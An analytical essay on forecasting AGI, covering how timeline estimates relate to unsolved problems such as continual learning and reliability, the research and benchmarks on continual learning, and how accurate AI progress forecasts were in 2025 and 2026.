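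Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct only if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall, and Trump won. One upset doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong and should have a much better than even chance at the last.

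Longer lists make this mistake worse. If a forecaster split each of the six problems into two parts and gave each part 70% again, the product would fall to 1.4%, even though nothing about AI would have changed.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring the problems. Someone may give AGI a 50% chance by 2032 because models keep improving, without asking what that requires. If AGI needs all six problems solved and they are independent, each must have an 89% chance of being solved by 2032, or about 27% a year over seven years. If either all six will be solved by then or none will, a 50% chance for each is enough. So a forecaster with short timelines needs to believe that the problems are closely related, that most of them are nearly solved, or that AGI doesn't need them.

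People disagree about how closely data efficiency, generalization and continual learning are related. In one online debate, a participant argued that the first two are mostly problems of continual learning, because a model that keeps learning on the job doesn't have to learn everything in advance. The other replied that a model could keep learning forever and still need thousands of examples of each new thing. The second participant is right that these are different abilities, but one discovery could still help with all of them.

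The six problems also shouldn't all be assigned the same 70%. Generalization looks closer to being solved than it did. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions.

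Reliability looks further off. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Astra could do 12-hour tasks by itself with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. On the kind of curve METR uses, a 99% success rate would limit Astra to tasks of about 20 seconds. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and in METR's November tests Astra could do longer tasks at the 50% success rate. Even so, Astra is far from the 99.999% that Bouchard's definition can require.

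### A score for AGI

One definition of AGI makes it unusually easy to see how a forecast date relates to unsolved problems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides this standard into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

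| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

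Hendrycks and colleagues call continual learning "long-term memory storage." Both models scored zero on their tests of it, which include remembering the name of someone the AI met yesterday, summarizing the end of a draft novel it read the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week.

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A straight line through the two scores reaches 95% in late August 2028. But a model with no memory storage can't score more than 90%, which the line passes in March 2028. Anyone who extends the line further is assuming progress on continual learning, although neither score is evidence of such progress.

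Memory retrieval and speed didn't improve either. If each ability continues at its own pace and stops at 10%, the total in August 2028 is only 73%, and it can never go above 77%. A straight-line forecast from the same two models therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster extends the total or its parts.

### What Khoja's forecast commits him to

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*).

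Even with full marks for everything else, such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage. No other ability can make up for those points, so Khoja's forecast implies at least a 50% chance of major progress on continual learning by the end of 2028 and at least an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Full marks for everything else are also far from certain, which raises the implied chances. If the other nine abilities have an 80% chance of being ready in time, given that continual learning is, the forecast implies a 62.5% chance for continual learning by the end of 2028.

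Khoja and Hiscott judged how big an advance each missing ability would take, and thought ordinary research and engineering could probably deliver all of them except continual learning. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. Hallucination, in which a model confidently makes things up, was a serious problem for GPT-5 but much less of one for Anthropic's models, so they thought developers could fix it. On a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, and Khoja and Hiscott's optimism about this ability rested mostly on the general pace of progress.

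They thought continual learning would take a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models, but not as big as the transformer. Gott's formula gives this some support. When they wrote, the first reasoning models were thirteen months old, so the formula would have given a 74% chance of another advance of that size by the end of 2028, though that advance could easily have been in something other than continual learning.

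Khoja's figures imply yearly rates of about 20% until the end of 2028 and 37% for the next two years. A rising rate makes sense if developers need the first few years for the ordinary engineering, or if more and more researchers are working on continual learning. In a later note, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The straight line predicts a score of about 70% at GPT-6 Astra's release in September, but there was no official score to compare it with.

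### Objections to the score

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ability scores, because a high score in mathematics can then make up for a zero in memory. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati averaged over a range of methods, from the ordinary mean to ones stricter than the geometric mean, and got 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

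On this scale, a straight line reaches 95% in August 2035, seven years later than on the original scale. Fourati's numbers have a weakness too, because they depend partly on the size of the tiny positive number used in place of zeros, which would otherwise override all the other values.

Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that an AI could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do, and they recommended publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also acknowledged that equal weights were only one reasonable choice. If memory storage counted for 4% instead of 10%, a model could pass 95% with no memory storage, and Khoja's forecast would no longer imply anything about continual learning.

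Another objection is that the score measures the wrong kind of breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the score covers many areas but doesn't require an AI to apply what it knows in new conditions. By this argument, a model could score 100% without having solved generalization. One forum critic also doubted that tests designed for people show the same abilities in an AI, since GPT-4 had scored above the human average of 100 on an IQ test in 2023. A possible reply is that the definition's tests cover much more than an IQ test does, and that GPT-4 scored only 27% on them.

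### Always twenty years away

We can infer much less about a particular problem from a rolling forecast. According to a joke much like Platt's law, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked this against 95 predictions made since 1950, reducing each to the year in which the predictor expected human-level AI. Of these, 34 placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

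Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data didn't record who was an expert. They had misread a column about whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Nobody redid the comparison with a proper list of experts, but AI Impacts had already divided the predictions into four groups, which served as a rough substitute. Armstrong calculated the share of each group's predictions that placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead: 54% for researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but stood by the broader conclusion that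 experts are bad at predicting AI, because they disagree widely and have often been wrong.

The joke is partly true, because "about twenty years" was the most popular answer, though most people gave a different one. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found almost no correlation between when people made a prediction and how far ahead they placed AI. The exceptions were the six predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the 30-year median. If early predictors had been like later ones, the chance of this would have been under 2%. The data probably also lean toward short waits, because people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to predict it in public, as MIRI noted.

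Most of these people named one date, so the predicted date moved later because new people kept making forecasts. Individuals can be more consistent. Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. This implies that everything a computer needs to pass the test will also be in place by then.

By contrast, suppose someone always gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years. With a constant hazard rate, that is 3.4% a year, so at the end of 2026 the forecast implies a 19% chance of AGI by the end of 2032. If AGI requires continual learning, the chance that continual learning is solved by then must be at least 19%. This minimum falls to 10% at the end of 2029 and 3.4% at the end of 2031, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind or learned anything about continual learning.

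A rolling forecast is also compatible with almost any view of the individual problems. One person may say "twenty years" because they expect continual learning to be solved next year and reliability to take much longer, while another may expect the reverse. Asking about each problem separately would show what they believe, as would asking what would change their forecast. Someone who has been saying "twenty years" since 2006 has kept the same number while AI learned to write, program and prove theorems. Either they have discovered new obstacles as large as the ones AI has overcome, or they didn't base their forecast on the obstacles that remained.

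Armstrong and Sotala suggested that these dates are so unreliable partly because people are fairly good at predicting how long hard work will take, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. In 2012, they took its age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. Gott's formula would have given an 8% chance of a proof within those 14 years.

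They thought that if AGI needed new ideas, it would be even harder to predict than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians at least know exactly what they have to prove. Continual learning is somewhere between the two. The memory tests in *A Definition of AGI* make it fairly clear what a solution would have to do, but a forecaster still has to guess how close any current idea is to passing them.

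## When will continual learning be solved?

In 2025, well-informed people predicted that continual learning would be solved anywhere from 2026 to the mid-2030s. They disagreed about both how hard the problem is and what would count as solving it. One forecaster might accept an assistant that looks up its notes on a user before replying, while another might require an AI that gets better at a job the way a new employee does.

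### Why models stop learning after release

After training a model, a company runs many identical copies of it for all its customers. The model's parameters, or weights, no longer change. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness and whatever has just happened but can't form new lasting memories. The model likewise has only what it learned in training and the text it is currently given.

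When a neural network learns something new, it can lose what it already knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since 1989. It is a problem for the obvious solution to continual learning, which is to keep training the model while people use it.

A network with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows the cause. Suppose both are 1. The network's answer to an old question is *a*, which is correct. Its answer to a new question is *a* + *b*, or 2, but it should be 4. Training raises both parameters equally, because both contributed to the error, until each is 2. The new answer is now correct, but the old one has changed from 1 to 2. Raising only *b*, to 3, would have fixed the new answer without changing the old one.

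A language model has billions of parameters, and each can affect many different answers. In ordinary training, developers mix material on all subjects so that the model keeps training on all of them. They could also mix old material into later training, but the more the model had learned, the more old material they would have to include.

Training a model on new facts can make it forget much of what it knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of extra ones, the score still fell by 71%.

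Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the parameters fixed and letting the model learn from its context or stored notes, or they can look for safer ways to update the parameters.

### Learning within a long context

A model's context is all the text it can take into account at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files. Each new word the model writes depends on all of this text, so examples and corrections can improve later answers even though the model's parameters stay the same. This is called in-context learning.

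In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel described writing an essay with a model. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it his version, it began to make good suggestions for the next one. When the session ended, it lost everything it had learned about his style.

A longer context postpones this loss. In 2025, GPT-5 could take in 400,000 tokens and the Claude and Gemini models over a million, according to Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. Everything Lambert had published there would have come to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in the Claude and Gemini models' context. A job involves much more. A video editor who reads, hears or says 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would go through 9 million words in six months, or about 125 working days. That is roughly 12 million tokens, without counting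 any video.

Models also make poor use of what does fit. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests AI systems on sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, the AI answers forty questions about an Amazon reviews database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can make up to fifteen exploratory queries per question and scores more for making fewer, so its score should rise as it learns how the database works. Halfway through, many of the names change, and the AI has to notice that some of what it learned is out of date.

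Each system attempted every problem both with its earlier experience and from a fresh start. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The best result was an average gain of 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. Models often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. In a sequence based on medical studies, no system learned the underlying patterns, though experts had judged them learnable. GPT-5.4's gain was 20.1%, but it came almost entirely from repeated practice under the same conditions and mostly disappeared when those conditions changed.

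Learning one thing in context can also interfere with learning another. Behrouz and colleagues tested a model on translating two languages that weren't in its training data, Manchu and Kalamang. The model could learn to translate either language from material in its context. When it had to learn both, one after the other, its translations became almost as bad as they were without the material.

### Notes and other external memory

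An AI can also keep notes as it works, such as facts, the user's preferences or a procedure that succeeded. Before a later task, a program finds the notes that look relevant and adds them to the context. The notes can cover years of work because they don't all have to fit in the context at once, but the AI has to decide what to write before it knows what it will need.

Patel thought notes would miss too much. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. However good the instructions became, nobody would learn to play from them. He had a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which replaces a long session with a summary when its context window fills up. It often undid hard-won improvements because the summary left out the reasons for them.

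Asawa and colleagues' results partly support him. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain fell from 25.4% to 18.2% when it had a notepad instead of its full history, and GPT-5.4's fell from 20.1% to 7.8%. But GPT-5.4 did as well with Mem0, a memory system that retrieves the ten most relevant notes at each step, as with its full history. Keeping the full history also had an advantage in this test because the sequences were only tens of problems long. Six months of work wouldn't fit in the context window, so an AI would need notes or summaries of some kind.

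By late 2026, products usually carried experience from one session to the next through external memory. ChatGPT keeps memories across chats, and Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex have built-in procedures for saving memories and reusable skills.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well such products do on realistic jobs. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one engineering job, the AI first has to work out which bug fixes affect an old processor design. In later assignments, it uses the results to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check the processor's security and write a notice for customers. The AI has to pass each assignment to unlock the next.

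The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 jobs, even with feedback and a second try at each assignment. It passed 86% of the first assignments. Of the later ones it reached, it passed 66% of the second, 69% of the third, 85% of the fourth and 70% of the fifth. This pattern is hard to interpret because later assignments have more requirements, but the AI only reaches them in the jobs it is best at. It may also fail because it can't do the work, not because it has forgotten something.

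The paper acknowledges that researchers would have to repeat the jobs with the AI's memory wiped before each one to separate ability from learning. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) is designed for this kind of comparison. It has five series of 100 tasks, and agents do each series both in sequence, keeping the skills they write down, and as independent tasks.

The software around a model made a large difference on the exam. The same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments with a program called Hermes-Agent and 17% with another called OpenClaw. Some of that difference may come from better memory, but the programs also differ in other ways.

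### Updating the parameters

In the two-parameter example, changing only *b* would have avoided the problem. Lin and colleagues did something similar in a real model. They replaced part of it with a memory of a million slots, only a few of which the model uses for each word. To teach it a new fact, they updated only the 500 slots that it used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text. The model learned the trivia at least as well as with ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but its score on the general-knowledge questions fell by 11% instead of 89%.

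This protection may also limit how much a model learns. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on a different small model and trained it on medical exam questions. The model forgot very little, but its score rose by only 2.5 percentage points, less than with the ordinary methods.

Another approach uses in-context learning to produce the lessons. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, train a model in three steps:

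1. The model answers a question without help.
2. A copy of the model that can also see an expert's answer to the question calculates how likely it would be to choose each word of the first answer, or a different word in its place.
3. A training program adjusts the original model's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's.

The copy acts as a teacher, and because it is the same model with some extra help, learning from it requires only small changes to the model. On a test of using software tools, the model chose correctly 42% of the time by itself and every time with an expert's example. When the researchers taught one model to use tools, then to answer science questions, then medical questions, it learned each skill without losing the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, it began to lose each skill as soon as it started on the next. But people learn far more than three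 skills at work, and someone had to supply the expert answers.

Behrouz and colleagues propose that models alternate between working and "sleeping." During sleep, a model moves what it has recently learned into parts that change less often, activating spare parameters so that it doesn't have to overwrite old ones. It then "dreams" by writing practice material about the new knowledge and training on the most useful pieces. In a test, a small model studied 200 passages and then answered 974 questions about them from memory. It got 46.2% right, compared with 31.9% before studying and 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is a large improvement, but the model still got more than half the questions wrong.

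A model may be able to edit its own parameters without training. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-parameter model its graded answers and access to its parameters. The model looked for the cause of its mistakes and changed the parameters directly, which made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on new problems. Its accuracy kept rising over eight sessions. In one family of models, only the largest succeeded, and the smaller ones made no changes or damaged themselves. If the ability keeps growing with size, the leading models might be much better at it, but this is only one experiment.

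Richard Sutton wants to replace language models with agents that learn from their own experience. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop.

These methods would still be hard to turn into a product. If every customer's model learned separately, the company would have to store different parameters for each customer. If all customers shared one model, it might reveal one customer's secrets to another. Companies also test models for safety before release, and a model that kept changing would need new tests. At the end of October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static."

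### From 2026 to the mid-2030s

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem, and he thought it was a major reason companies couldn't use models as they use employees. He would bet at even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human." For instance, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor.

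Patel saw no obvious way to add this ability to current models. But he thought seven years was a long time, because GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-1 already used the approach that led to GPT-5, while Patel couldn't yet identify an approach to continual learning. At the transformer's pace, researchers would have to demonstrate one by the middle of 2027, though the recent experiments on small models might turn out to have done so.

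Other past intervals give different answers. Catastrophic forgetting, an old problem of neural networks, had been known for 37 years by 2026, so Gott's formula gives about a 14% chance of a solution by the end of 2032. The chance is 48% if we instead treat continual learning as a fairly new problem of language models and start the count with GPT-3 in 2020, when large language models first became good at in-context learning.

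One person who replied to Patel had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. They gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, mainly because they expected AI to speed up the research. In their scenario, this learning starts crudely, with companies retraining a model on its recent work every week and later every day.

In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI might not need a different kind of learning. People often learn at work by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Greenblatt thought AI was worse than people at judging its own work and needed more examples, but was improving on both counts. He also thought a bit of extra training would fix AI's performance on the podcast tasks that frustrated Patel, and that companies hadn't made this easy because most useful tasks had other bottlenecks.

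In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would be real progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, which would put it between 2031 and 2036.

Part of Patel's evidence was that AI companies were paying other companies to build practice environments where models learned to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. One could answer that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers, but pointed out that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace.

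Patel's example was a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel replied that her job consists of many such small tasks, which vary between laboratories and from day to day, so it would never be worth building a training program for each one.

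Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to get agents working properly. He listed continual learning as one of several things they lacked, along with skill at using computers, so his estimate covers more than continual learning.

People at Anthropic were more optimistic. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that existing ideas, or ones close to them, might be enough. If so, no breakthrough is needed, but making an idea work can still take years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way in 2026."

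### Would more context be enough?

Lambert replied to Patel in Interconnects that AI doesn't need to learn as people do, just as engineers didn't have to copy birds to get from the Wright brothers' airplane to the Boeing 737. In Lambert's view, continual learning is a problem of building better systems around models, which need more information about a person's work and more computing power to use it. Lambert expected tools to manage this information better in 2026, and models to use it in 2027 in a way that feels like rapid adaptation and is hard to tell from continual learning.

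Some good evidence supports this view. Software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between requests greatly raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing its parameters. The gap between Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw also suggests that developers can achieve a lot by improving the software.

It is less clear that more powerful models will learn better from the same experience. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 had a gain of 19.5%, compared with 25.4% for Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from the same company. The margins of error overlap, so Opus may not be worse, but the result doesn't suggest that it is better.

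Steven Byrnes raises a deeper objection. He argues that a system trained to imitate people can't be turned into one that keeps learning. A model that has read the records of thousands of chess players can imitate a beginner or an expert because it has seen both. But to imitate someone who spends a year mastering a completely new game, it would have to make that person's discoveries itself, because no record shows them. With fixed parameters, it would have to fit a year of discoveries into its context and build each one on the last.

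The objection is too strong if it means that imitation can't produce any ability to learn. Models acquired in-context learning by predicting text that people wrote, and Shenfeld and colleagues used that ability to make lasting changes to the parameters. But their method has a limit that fits Byrnes's argument. The teacher is the same model with an example in its context, so it can't pass on anything the model couldn't learn from its context.

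Lambert's view could also be right for most practical purposes even if Byrnes is right about the theory. If the length of the tasks AI can finish keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will reach six months, up from one week for GPT-6 Astra, sometime between 2028 and mid-2029. But a model could do very well on METR's self-contained tasks without ever getting better at a particular job, the kind of improvement Patel wanted from his video editor.

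### The comparison with in-context learning

Patel thinks progress on continual learning will be gradual, as it was for in-context learning. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its context. That was impressive, but GPT-3 hadn't solved in-context learning, and its context held only about 2,000 tokens. Five years later, the longest contexts were about 500 times as long and models used them much better, but there was still plenty of room for improvement.

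If continual learning follows the same pattern, there won't be a single day when someone solves it. Patel also concluded that the first company to make progress wouldn't leave the others far behind, since they could try the new feature, work out how it was done and copy it.

In-context learning still has obvious weaknesses six and a half years after GPT-3. If a first version of continual learning came out at the end of 2026 and improved at the same pace, it would still have obvious weaknesses in mid-2033. This fits the forecast Patel made in December 2025 better than his earlier date of 2032. But in-context learning is only one past case, and companies now have far more money and researchers than OpenAI had in 2020.

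In-context learning appeared without anyone designing it and improved as models got bigger. Most methods for updating parameters, by contrast, need special designs, and apart from Liu's experiment there is little sign that they will improve simply because models grow.

Mistakes also matter more when they last. If a model misunderstands something in its context, the user can start a new session, but a bad change to the parameters stays and may affect unrelated answers. Patel expects companies to release a "broken early version" because they compete to bring out new features quickly. They may, however, be more cautious with continual learning, since a model that learns the wrong thing from its users could embarrass them or do harm. If so, the first public version might come later than the GPT-3 comparison suggests but work better.

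### What would count as a solution?

The forecasts in the table sound as if they are about the same event, but they use quite different standards.

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | A "satisfying" solution | 2026 |
| Patel (December 2025) | A company releases a first version | 2026 |
| Lambert | AI systems seem to adapt rapidly, by whatever method | 2027 |
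| *AI 2027* co-author | AI learns on the job like a person | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel (June 2025) | AI learns any white-collar job like a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Patel (December 2025) | Human-level continual learning | 2031 to 2036 |
| Karpathy | Agents work properly, which also requires other advances | About 2035 |

Patel could be right about 2026 and 2032 at the same time, and Lambert could be right about 2027 without contradicting him. Four tests would make it clearer what each forecaster expects:

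- **Reset test:** The AI does a series of related tasks twice, once with its earlier experience and once with its memory wiped before each task. The difference in its scores shows how much it learned.
- **Delay test:** Someone teaches the AI something, gives it months of unrelated work that won't fit in its context, and then checks whether it can still use the lesson.
- **Erasure test:** The testers delete the AI's context and all its notes. Anything it still knows about its recent experience must be in its parameters.
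- **Hiring test:** An AI and a new employee start the same job with the same feedback. After six months, their manager compares their work without knowing who did which.

The testers should also check that the AI can still do everything it could do before.

An AI with excellent notes might pass the reset and delay tests but would fail the erasure test. Lambert would have no reason to object to that, but someone who thinks lasting learning has to change the parameters wouldn't call the problem solved. Conversely, the model that studied 200 passages would partly pass an erasure test, because it answered questions without the passages, but it would be very bad at editing videos.

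The hiring test is closest to what Patel had in mind, and it applies regardless of how the AI learns. It is also by far the hardest and slowest of the four. To confirm a forecast of human-level learning by the end of 2028, such a test would have to begin by the middle of that year.

### The predictions for 2026

Lambert's prediction of "better context management" for 2026 has probably come true, since AI products now save and reuse much more information about their users' work. The prediction is vague enough, though, that almost any improvement would fulfill it.

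Patel's prediction of a first version is harder to judge. Google's sleep framework is progress, and Google calls it continual learning, so it would count if a research announcement is enough. But Patel was thinking of a feature that other companies could try out and copy, and Google had presented research on small models. The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude are products, but they don't change the models' parameters and existed in some form before his prediction.

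Douglas's prediction looks wrong by any demanding standard. In the best controlled test, the top system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement from experience, and in late October Google's researchers were still describing lasting learning as something deployed models lacked. The evidence is incomplete, though, because neither *Continual Learning Bench* nor *Continual Learning Exam* tested GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models, which may be better at learning from experience. AI companies may also have unreleased systems that work well. If "satisfying" only means that users are happy with how their assistant remembers them, some people would say the prediction has come true.

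The lack of a breakthrough so far slightly weakens the case for 2032. If Patel's even odds in June 2025 came from a constant hazard rate, a year and a half without human-like learning would have lowered the chance of getting it by the end of 2032 from 50% to about 43%. But he also said then that he saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models. Researchers have since published several methods that let small models keep learning with much less forgetting, which is a good reason to move the estimate back up.

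## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Predictions about continual learning are hard to score because people disagree about what would count as solving it. Predictions about test scores, task lengths and company revenues are easier to score. On most of these measures, AI progressed faster in 2025 and 2026 than forecasters had expected.

### Eighteen months of predictions

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months with what happened. The forecasts came from AI experts, company leaders, the general public, Todd himself and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record at predicting world events. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

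Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts came closer but still underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

Some of Todd's forecasts come from the panel, a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. He joined that August and was more optimistic than most members, but two of his five formal forecasts were still much too low. He expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

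An earlier group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey by the organization AI Digest, in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers, predicted around the end of 2024 what AI would do by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. The table combines their forecasts with those Todd reviewed.

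| What they predicted | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By the end of 2025** | | | |
| FrontierMath | Survey of 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Survey of 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Survey of 421 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | Survey of 421 | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Survey of 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
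| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| **By the end of 2026** | | | |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The revenue figures are annualized, meaning they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Todd did better on the time horizon. He expected six hours by the end of 2026, which still looked about right in October. But his FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the survey's for the end of 2025, even though he made it more than half a year after the survey.

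### Why the forecasts were too slow

Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster rate would last. Todd often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

This sort of compromise can produce large errors when growth is exponential. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. Over two years, the old trend gives an 11-fold increase and the new one a 64-fold increase. A compromise doubling time of five and a half months gives a 21-fold increase, about a third of what the new trend gives.

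Leaning toward past averages, as Kahneman and Tversky advised, was still reasonable at the time, because a few months of fast progress are fairly weak evidence. Someone who always assumes that the latest speedup will continue would have done very well in this period, but would do badly whenever a speedup fades.

Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12% than a rise from 10% to 20%.

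The method of extrapolation can change a forecast a lot. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Adding percentage points at the same pace for nine more months gives 70% by September 2026. Extrapolating the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), which rose 34-fold in that year, gives 91%. The actual score was 94%.

But the result also depends on the starting point. The forecasters started from 2%, and soon afterward, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 24%. Starting from o3, the same method gives only 55% for September 2026.

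### The review after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt made a similar compromise in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, he thought much more reinforcement learning and bigger training runs might cause a sudden jump, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours.

He calculated that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. This made progress about 50% faster than its historical rate, though o3 might have caused a one-time jump and progress since then might have been closer to normal. Developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning and done several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but neither had produced a very large jump.

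Greenblatt then predicted that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 170 days for about the next two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. He also lowered his chance of AI fully automating AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. One reader asked whether he had inferred too much from a single release, since OpenAI might have cared more about making GPT-5 cheap to run than about impressing people.

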